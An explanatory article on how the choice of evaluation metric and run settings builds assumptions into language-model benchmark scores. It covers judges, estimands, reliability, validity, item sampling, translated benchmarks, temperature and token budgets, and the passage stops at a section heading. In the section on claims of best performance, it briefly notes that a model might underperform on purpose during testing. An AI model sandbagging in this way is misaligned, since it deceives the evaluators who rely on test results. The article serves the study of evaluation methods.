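# How the choice of evaluation metric builds in assumptions about the AI system being measured

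## What a metric is and where its assumptions enter

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring its responses. Researchers usually evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items (questions, prompts or tasks) together with a metric. The metric is the full rule for turning the model's responses into a number. It covers both how each response is scored and how the scores are combined, so two teams that report "accuracy" on the same questions may have used different metrics.

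Benchmarks strongly influence AI research and are now used in law. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Researchers have also worried for decades about what evaluation results mean. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their complaints into 22 recurring kinds. Of the 192 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research,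 90 dealt with metrics and 48 with data.

### The score as a formula

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, gives unsafe answers less often. The evaluator writes 100 prompts and gives each one once to A and once to B. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, marks each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. A gets 8 unsafe marks and B gets 12, so A scores 0.08 and B 0.12, where lower is better.

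In words, the score is the average, over items and attempts, of the mark that the judge gives to each response, with the run settings held fixed. In symbols:

S(m) = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ J(Rᵢⱼ, Pᵢ), where Rᵢⱼ = m(Pᵢ; φ) on attempt j

Here m is the system, Pᵢ is the i-th of n prompts, Rᵢⱼ is the system's response to that prompt on the j-th of k attempts, and J is the judge's mark. The run settings, φ, are everything the evaluator fixes when running the model, such as the standing instructions, the tools, the maximum response length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The comparison of two systems is the difference between their averages. In the example, n is 100, k is 1 and the difference is 0.04. The same form also applies to other designs. In *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which deals with interactive systems, the average runs over the turns of a conversation,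 and the unit can be a prompt, a simulated conversation or a real user.

Every symbol stands for a choice that the evaluator could have made differently. The letter m stands for a configuration, which includes more than the model. Huang (2026) explains in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that each row on a leaderboard for AI agents describes a model together with its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic around it), its stopping rule and its budget. If chatbot A runs behind a content filter and B does not, the filter may account for the gap of 0.04. The Pᵢ are 100 of all the prompts that users might type. The choice of judge, J, can change which system ranks first. Huang notes that on a benchmark called AgentRewardBench, human experts' marks put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge's marks put GPT-4o first. The evaluator could also replace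 the summation signs with another rule. With k = 5, for example, a prompt could count against a chatbot if any of the five responses is unsafe, which would raise each score or leave it the same.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They write the score as nested functions, S = A(E(I(m, P(D)))). A dataset D is put into a prompt format P, the model m answers under an inference procedure I, a procedure E extracts and marks the answers, and A aggregates the marks. An error at one stage carries through to every later stage. In one benchmark, the code stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before its answer, reached a line break in the reasoning and so produced no answer. When the researchers let the model finish and removed the reasoning before extracting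 the answer, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

The largest effects in that audit are breakdowns of this sort, and they often affect only one model. Changing how the answer is extracted, for example, moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect among the affected models was 1.3 points. Smaller shifts can still change a ranking. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks under one standard set of choices, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

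### Four levels, from concept to number

The formula starts from prompts and responses, and by then the evaluator has already decided what "unsafe" means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow from political science a framework that puts this decision in view. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a word such as "safety".
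2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things that somebody could observe.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce marks: guidelines for annotators, classifiers, scoring rules, rules of aggregation.
4. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. At the first level, the phrase covers every group and every notion of demeaning. At the second level, they choose particular groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They then define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. The third level adds what is needed to obtain that number: people to count the patterns, guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a procedure for adding up the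 counts.

Keeping the levels apart helps an evaluator locate a fault. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition needs repair, and better annotators would not help. If a bug drops one pattern from the total, the instrument is broken, though the definition may be fine. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level straight to the third, which leaves the definition implicit in the code and hard for anyone outside the team to dispute. Even a precise definition can fail to capture the intended concept. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who defines a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any program can apply this definition without error, but the result has nothing to do with safety.

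After defining the concept, the evaluator must also decide where to look for it. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) give measurement tasks a common template: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For the two chatbots, that might be the share (amount) of unsafe content (concept) in single responses (instances) to the prompts of ordinary users (population). The evaluator needs to define all four parts. Prompts that testers wrote to provoke bad behavior come from a different population, so using them to estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe answers would probably give far too high a figure.

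### Estimand and estimate

Such a template specifies what statisticians call an estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluator wants to know, defined over all the cases of interest and not only those tested. An estimate is the number that the evaluator computes from the tested cases as evidence about the estimand.

The 100 prompts can serve as an example. Say that 50 are ordinary questions and 50 are deliberate provocations. A gives 2 unsafe answers to the ordinary questions and 6 to the provocations; B gives 1 and 11. If the estimand is the unsafe rate on an even mix of the two kinds, the estimates are 8% for A and 12% for B. But perhaps the evaluator wants the rate among real users, and 90% of what they type is ordinary. Then the two kinds need different weights:

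- A: 0.9 × 2/50 + 0.1 × 6/50 = 4.8%
- B: 0.9 × 1/50 + 0.1 × 11/50 = 4.0%

After the reweighting, B looks safer on the same 200 responses, though with counts this small, chance could explain either order. This method, which Huang calls direct standardization, works only for kinds of prompt on which the evaluator has tested both systems. If the test had contained no ordinary questions, no choice of weights could have supplied the missing half.

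A single score can be used to estimate two different quantities, even when all the prompts are of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The point estimates may be nearly equal, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it must also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

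Comparing two systems requires comparable estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate of patients on a new treatment with the three-year survival rate of patients on the standard one. Enrolling more patients would not make this comparison valid. An evaluator makes the same mistake by giving system A ten attempts at each prompt and counting the prompt against it if any response is unsafe, while giving system B only one attempt.

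### Reliability and validity

An estimate can miss its target because its reliability or its validity is low. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended concept.

Suppose the evaluator runs chatbot A on the 100 prompts three times and counts 8, 8 and 9 unsafe responses. The measurement is reliable, at least across reruns. If the counts had been 3, 8 and 16, it would have been unreliable, and the evaluator could have learned little from a single run. Suppose also that safety experts read the responses from the first run and find 20 that are unsafe under the evaluator's own definition. The automatic judge caught the 8 that contained abusive words but missed the 12 that gave dangerous medical advice in polite language. Further runs would keep producing counts near 8. This is why *Do Psychometric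 Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which tests psychological questionnaires on language models, describes high reliability as necessary for high validity but not sufficient.

Agreement across reruns is also only one kind of reliability. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied the judge, the wording of the judging prompt and the temperature on 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and estimated how much each contributed to the uncertainty of the average. Differences between the three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than half a percent. An evaluator who reran the test many times with one judge would have missed the largest source of variance. The analysis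 cannot show which judge is right. Messing says that requires outside evidence, such as responses that people have labeled. Evaluators can also gather evidence of validity by comparing the score with measures of the same concept and of different ones.

### An assumption at work

An assumption of a metric is a statement about the system that must be true for the number to mean what people take it to mean. The same number can therefore require few assumptions or many, depending on the claim it is used to support. "The judge marked 8 of A's 100 responses unsafe" is a description that assumes almost nothing about A, while "A is safer than B" assumes a great deal. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra requires only modest further assumptions,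 but concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires much stronger ones.

Even plain averaging involves an assumption once somebody reads the average as the amount of some property that the system has. An average gives every item the same weight, and so treats all items as equally informative about the same thing. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, worked out what this commits an evaluator to. Suppose that a model's total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability, and that at any given ability the answers to different items are independent. Compare two patterns of answers with the same total. In one the model passes item a and fails item b; in the other it fails a and passes b; all else is equal. If only the total matters, the relative probability of the two patterns must be the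 same for weak models and strong ones. With p for the probability of passing, that means that

[pₐ / (1 − pₐ)] × [(1 − p_b) / p_b]

is a constant. The odds of passing item a are then a fixed multiple of the odds of passing item b at every level of ability. Items may differ in difficulty, but greater ability must raise the odds on all of them by the same factor. Psychologists call this the Rasch model, and it leaves room for only one underlying ability.

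If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other, so no two items should correlate negatively across models. Truong and colleagues used violations of this pattern to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and human reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. In GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, about 5% of the questions were invalid, and after they were revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second place. Sound items can also correlate negatively if the benchmark draws on several distinct abilities, in which case the assumption of a single ability is wrong.

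The assumption could easily fail for chatbots A and B. If all of A's unsafe answers are bad medical advice and all of B's are insults, 0.08 and 0.12 may not measure a single quantity called safety. The prompts may also differ in how informative they are. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes a collection of 5,255 items, many of which reveal little about a given model because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. If 70 of the evaluator's 100 prompts are so mild that no chatbot answers them unsafely, A's rate on the other 30 is 27% and B's is 40%. The order is the same, but the gap grows from 4 points to 13, so its size depends on how many harmless prompts the evaluator happened to include.

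Averaging is one step among several, and each of the others brings in assumptions of its own. For the two chatbots, typical ones are these:

| Step | A typical assumption |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | Unsafe behavior is one property, and the definition covers all of it. |
| Select the items | The chatbots behave on these 100 prompts as they would on the prompts of real users. |
| Set up the run | The chatbots behave under the test settings as they do in ordinary use. |
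| Score the responses | Every response is either safe or unsafe, and the judge can tell which equally well for A and for B. |
| Aggregate the marks | All prompts are equally informative about the same thing. |
| Fit a statistical model | One unobserved quantity per chatbot explains its pattern of marks. |
| Choose the sample size | The outcome on one prompt or attempt does not depend on the outcome on another. |

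## Define the concept and choose the test items

### State the claim

Before writing any prompts, the evaluator of chatbots A and B should decide what claim the score must support. The claim may concern what a system can do at its best, what it usually does, or how often it does something rare. Each claim needs its own estimand, and the same system can score very differently on them.

Suppose a model writes a working piece of attack software in 1 attempt out of 20. It can do the task, so a claim about its best performance is true. A user who asks once will probably get nothing that works, but someone who can recognize a working program and has time for many attempts will almost certainly get one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of dangerous capabilities in which the highest scores came from responses that the models seldom produced, so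 success was possible but unlikely.

Claims about best performance are hard to refute, because a failure may only show that the evaluator did not try hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that the effort needed depends on the danger. If the worry is criminal misuse, the evaluator needs to get at least as much out of the model as criminals could. Giving testers more access than the public has, such as a version without safety training, may achieve this. If the worry is that the model will cause harm on its own, the evaluator has to come close to the limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that a test has done this, partly because a model might underperform on purpose.

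A small test can also miss rare behavior. If chatbot A gives a dangerous answer in 1 ordinary conversation out of 10,000, a test of 100 ordinary prompts will show no dangerous answers 99% of the time. But with a million conversations a day, A would give about 100 such answers daily. The evaluator can collect far more ordinary prompts, or write prompts that provoke the behavior more often. Provoking the behavior helps to find faults but does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

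### Concepts that cause the scores and concepts composed of them

The evaluator also needs a view of how the concept relates to the items. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) contrasts melancholia with life stress. Melancholia makes people tired, lowers their mood and disturbs their sleep, so a questionnaire about these symptoms measures several effects of one condition. Losing a job, getting divorced and losing a relative all add to life stress, but life stress doesn't cause these events, and someone who has lost a job may not be divorced. Psychologists call a concept like melancholia reflective and a concept like life stress formative.

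If the concept causes the scores, a simple model for the score on item i is

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the amount of the concept that a subject has, λᵢ is the item's loading (how strongly the concept affects the score), and εᵢ is everything else that affects it. Suppose that these other influences are unrelated to η and to one another. The covariance of two items is then

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ Var(η)

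This covariance is positive whenever both loadings are positive and the models differ in η, so items that measure a single ability should correlate across models.

The loadings are specific to the population being tested, so they may not carry over from people to language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, checked this for a questionnaire item that psychologists use to measure open-mindedness, in which people rate how inventive they are. The item's loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in their answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. Sühr and colleagues treated repeated runs of one model as a population, which they admit is open to dispute, and they had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. Still, the result doesn't support reading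 GPT-4's answer to this item as a sign of open-mindedness in the human sense.

A correlation between benchmark scores does not by itself identify their common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, two mathematics benchmarks. If their scores correlate no more closely with each other than with scores on history trivia, there is little reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular. Both may reflect a general strength at benchmarks, which could come from model size and the amount of training data.

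For a composed concept the equation runs in the opposite direction:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

The items x make up the concept, the weights γ set how much each contributes, and ζ stands for whatever the items leave out. The equation does not require the items to correlate. One example is the Apgar score, which Chouldechova and colleagues mention as a measure designed for practical use. A doctor or midwife gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color) and adds up the points. The signs often correlate because a lack of oxygen affects all of them, but the score does not depend on that, since a baby with a strong heartbeat who is not breathing properly still needs help.

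This difference determines which checks make sense. When a concept causes the scores, its items are more or less interchangeable, and dropping one makes the measurement less precise without changing its meaning. In a composed index such as the Apgar score, dropping an item such as breathing would change what the score means. A high correlation between two items in such an index suggests that one of them is redundant. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* warns that the usual internal-consistency statistics can lead researchers to drop good items from this kind of index. To tell the two kinds apart quickly, *Indexing vs. Measuring* suggests trying to imagine a second version of the test with entirely new items, which is easy for a vocabulary test but hard for the Apgar score.

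Safety could be either kind of concept. If a chatbot's safe answers all come from a single disposition to refuse harmful requests, Truong and colleagues' search for negatively correlated items is a fair way to find faulty prompts. But if the evaluator means a list of separate requirements, such as giving sound medical advice, not insulting people and not helping to build weapons, the same search could flag good prompts.

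A composed concept also requires the evaluator to choose weights. Avila and colleagues consider plain addition reasonable when a concept causes the scores, because random errors tend to cancel out. In a composed score, addition can hide a serious failure behind high scores elsewhere. If the evaluator doesn't state the weights, the number of items sets them. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Law therefore counts nearly six times as much as chemistry, though nobody has argued that it is nearly six times as good an indicator of general ability. A model that scores 5 points higher than a rival on law and 20 points lower on chemistry comes out 1.3 points ahead over the two subjects together.

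Some methodologists would give up composed concepts altogether. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a paper in the philosophy of science, describes two of their objections. First, such concepts mix things with different effects. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two types that affect heart disease differently, so a change in the total has no definite effect on the disease. Second, the meaning of a composed concept changes with its weights. If one researcher weights income, education and occupation to predict life expectancy and another weights them to predict happiness, both may call the result socioeconomic status although they have built different measures. In response, the paper argues that a composed concept should be tailored to a stated purpose and that its weights should change when the purpose does. This seems a good rule for safety scores. A school and a software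 company might reasonably weight insults and insecure code differently, and each could defend its total by pointing to its purpose, whereas a total with no stated purpose is much harder to defend.

### Items as a sample from a population

For any kind of concept, the test items are a sample from some population of cases, and that population is part of the concept's definition. Bean and colleagues give the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is evidence of how well it solves problems with convenient numbers, but would not predict how well it solves problems with large ones.

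In safety testing, the population matters even more, because some kinds of harmful request are much rarer than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, taking refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

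- Self-harm: 2.2% not refused × 5 prompts in 10,000 = about 1 in 100,000
- Hate and toxicity: 4.9% not refused × 14 prompts in 10,000 = about 7 in 100,000

The failure rate for hate is about twice the rate for self-harm on the benchmark, and about six times the rate after the adjustment. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble real prompts in the same category. It also does not account for severity, and one harmful answer about suicide may well matter more than six hateful jokes.

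### What benchmark developers do in practice

Bean and colleagues studied how researchers make these choices. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

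| What the developers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept | 78.2% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Used human exams or other existing sources, at least in part | 38.2% |
| Scored by exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Scored by exact matching only | 40.7% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
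| Offered evidence of validity | 53.4% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", for which many definitions are possible. Some benchmarks gave no definition, so only about 41% had one that researchers widely agree on. The developers described their concept as having several parts in 61.2% of cases and as a single whole in 36.5%. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately, which lets readers see the scores behind a total and apply their own weights.

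Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare with older ones. But it also means somebody else chose the population, often for another purpose, and the items may already be in the models' training data. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the developers selected items only by taking what was easily available. Exact matching, which counts a response as correct only if identical to the reference answer, also limits the choice of items because it suits questions with one short answer. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

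These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything after 2024. However, Yu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. In that review, 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks that the developers had specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 34% came with a statement of which risks they left out.

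### When "harmful" prompts are not harmful

Poorly chosen items can make a safety score almost meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this with prompts from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which compared jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Chu and colleagues had written 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of use that large AI companies prohibit. As a baseline, they gave the models the unaltered prompts, with one attempt at each. Their judge counted 31% of the responses from Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of those from Vicuna 7B as successful attacks. In some categories, including adult content, baseline rates reached 80% to 94%.

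One of the adult-content prompts is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A helpful answer to either would not break any reasonable reading of the companies' policies, so the models' safeguards may not be as weak as these rates suggest.

Chouldechova and colleagues then went through the ten prompts on political activities, comparing each with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues did their study. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They sorted the prompts by whether a model that complied would break the policy:

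- One prompt was a clear violation. It asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages.
- Seven were borderline. One asks whether the model can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, without naming a campaign or a group. A model could truthfully say yes and produce nothing. Llama 3 took the question to be about marketing.
- Two were clearly not violations. One asks whether the model can generate policy proposals for a candidate, and Llama 3 responded by asking for more details.

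Chatbot A scores 80% if it complies with eight of these ten prompts and the judge marks every compliant response as unsafe. If A refused the one clear violation and the borderline responses turn out to be acceptable, it never broke the policy. If it complied with the clear violation and all seven borderline prompts, and a strict reader counts all of these as violations, it broke the policy eight times. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Rerunning the prompts or using a judge that detects compliance perfectly would not narrow this range, because the problem is in the prompts. A chatbot that refused to discuss dating apps at all would also appear safer than A, even though this is the wrong behavior.

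The sorting is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI has since revised its policy several times. Chouldechova and colleagues also published a prompt-by-prompt analysis for only one category, so the same proportions may not hold for all 160 prompts. Even so, the example casts doubt on comparisons between categories. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the developers wrote milder prompts about adult content. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts came from real use, since the difference would then show which kind of undesirable response users encounter more often.

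### When the items change and the name stays

Developers often test models in other languages by translating an English benchmark and keeping its name. An evaluator who reports a model's score on "MMLU in Swedish" as a measure of how much it knows in Swedish is still using questions from a pool that American researchers selected. Using the same procedure in every language does not guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measuring toxic speech in Canada calls for one definition but separate procedures in English and French, because toxic speech takes different forms in each language.

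In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested how well machine-translated MMLU can stand in for tests that people wrote in the local language. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and compared the rankings within each pair using Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was highest (0.89) for Skolprov, a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, and lowest (0.51) for SwedishFacts, which covers Swedish people and events. Ignoring ties, translated MMLU put about 19 out of 20 pairs of models in the same order as Skolprov, but only about three out of four in the same order as SwedishFacts.

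High agreement could just mean that strong models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. The improvement was robust in four of the seven pairs. For Skolprov, the share of variance explained rose by 12.8 percentage points. The improvement was less stable in two pairs. One of these was the Danish citizenship test, where the translated score added only 0.9 points even though the two rankings agreed fairly well, at 0.82. There was no significant improvement for SwedishFacts.

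The most likely explanation is overlap in content. Chemistry and medicine are much the same in Sweden as in the United States, but MMLU has few questions about Swedish public figures. SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended questions, so format may explain part of the result. And a Norwegian quiz with many questions about Norway's culture and geography still agreed with translated MMLU at 0.85, and was one of the four robust cases. On this evidence, a translated benchmark can support a claim about academic knowledge in another language, but a claim about knowledge of the country needs local questions.

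### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Mislabelled prompts and unsuitable translations often go unnoticed because developers rarely have to state their assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that regulators require them to do so when they use evaluations to argue that a system is safe. Developers would publish each assumption with a justification, and outside experts would review both.

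Their main concern is tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators usually test a model on a safer substitute for the dangerous task, such as a simplified hacking exercise, and treat failure as a sign that the model cannot do the real thing. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this reasoning rests on three assumptions:

1. The evaluators have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
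2. A model that fails the substitute task cannot do the dangerous one.
3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

The second assumption requires success on the substitute to be necessary for success on the dangerous task. A high correlation between the two tasks would not be enough, because a single alternative route to the same harm would make the assumption false. Predicting the dangers of future models takes further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

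Barnett and Thiergart think that developers with enough expert knowledge of how criminals work may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people. They see no way at present to justify them for systems that might cause harm on their own. They would also let regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate. If regulators applied this rule strictly to autonomous systems, it could stop work on advanced models until the science of evaluation improves, even where no test has found any danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept this consequence because they think a test without justified assumptions supports conclusions only about the tasks in the test.

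Publishing a detailed account of possible threats could also give ideas to malicious actors, so Barnett and Thiergart would allow developers to withhold what is unsafe to release. The public would then be unable to check some of the most important assumptions, and much would depend on the outside experts. A list also cannot include an assumption that nobody has thought of, and this gap matters most for the claim that every threat has been covered.

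Bean and colleagues suggest a milder form of disclosure, a checklist on definitions, test items, scoring and statistics. They ask benchmark developers to publish their answers in an appendix and explain any omissions. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the checklist, so they have less reason to comply, but it takes little effort and anyone can adopt it without waiting for a law. For chatbots A and B, a useful entry could be as short as this: "We wrote the 100 prompts ourselves, half of them to provoke unsafe answers, and have not compared them with real use."

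## Fix the settings under which the model is run

Once the prompts are ready, the evaluator has to run chatbots A and B on them, which means choosing a value for every run setting. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model, so it is best written S(m, φ), where φ again stands for the settings. Anyone who reports that "A scored 0.08" and names no settings assumes that S(A, φ) is the same for every reasonable φ. A comparison requires less. It is enough that a change of settings moves both chatbots by the same amount:

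S(m, φ) = a(m) + b(φ)

The term b(φ) then cancels out of the difference between A and B. This weaker assumption fails whenever a setting helps one model more than another. For each setting, it takes a specific form:

| Run setting | What a comparison of two models assumes |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording and answer format | Both models understand the request and can answer in the required form. |
| Temperature | Answers at the test temperature are typical of those that users get. |
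| Worked examples | The examples help both models equally. |
| Token or reasoning budget | A model that ran out of tokens would have failed anyway. |
| Scaffold and tools | The software suits both models equally well. |
| Provider | The company that hosts each model runs it correctly. |

Even a developer's own table of results can include scores obtained under different settings. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* examines a table that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives several models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, but only the scores of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable with each other.

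### Prompts, temperature and worked examples

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compares how four popular software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each library uses a different prompt, and two of the four prompts tell the model to think step by step. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

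When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the model's average score on 198 questions ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the implementation the same. For current reasoning models on simple multiple-choice tests, the wording of the prompt probably matters little. Epoch AI notes that it mattered more for older models and can still have a large effect on agents.

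Temperature matters more when the evaluator is looking for rare behavior. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs give nearly the same response. Suppose chatbot A, at the temperature its users get, gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 20 attempts. At temperature 0 the evaluator would probably never see that answer. The results would be easier to reproduce, but they would describe a more predictable chatbot than the one people use. In its own evaluations, Epoch AI keeps each model's default temperature, leaves the standing instructions empty and gives no worked examples.

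Worked examples are sample questions with answers that the evaluator places before the real question to show what kind of response is wanted. The number of examples varies by benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) followed a public leaderboard in using 5 examples for MMLU, 10 for HellaSwag (a commonsense test) and 25 for ARC (a school science test). Examples may greatly improve the score of a model that has rarely seen the format but help little if the model is already familiar with it, so the number of examples can affect which of two models scores higher.

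### Token budgets

A token budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may process before it has to stop. This limit can greatly affect how well agents perform. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from running recent models with very large budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Around 8% of AISI's own short hacking exercises required at least 10 million tokens to solve.

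A low token limit cuts off long tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the larger budget.

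In another analysis of hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(T)

Here T is the number of tokens and b is the gain per doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings. Each doubling adds as many tokens as the previous budget, so measuring a full curve takes many tokens. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

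These results also depend on the feedback the agent gets while it works. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been received. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. AISI's hacking tests always gave this second kind of feedback, so the 14-hour estimate applies to an agent that is told when it has succeeded. That is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking for medical advice usually has no such check. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, extra tokens made little difference because every model's score leveled off within the usual budget.

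*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that the curves of models' performance against token budget cross, so the same benchmark can rank the models differently at different budgets. On some tests, however, the limit hardly matters. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, switching reasoning on helped a lot, but raising the budget after that helped very little. At the medium setting, the models used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, between 7% and 20% of their limit. Raising a limit that no model comes near will not change much, so evaluators should report the tokens used along with the limit.

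A published score may also reflect a budget far from what users choose. Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* (2026), gives Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, a score of 65 at maximum effort on its index, where the median is 40. The run produced 275 million output tokens, against a median of 72.8 million, and cost $26.54 per task. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, for most tasks. The score is good evidence of what Fable 5.2 can do when cost hardly matters, but weaker evidence of what a typical Claude user gets.

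### Scaffolds and providers
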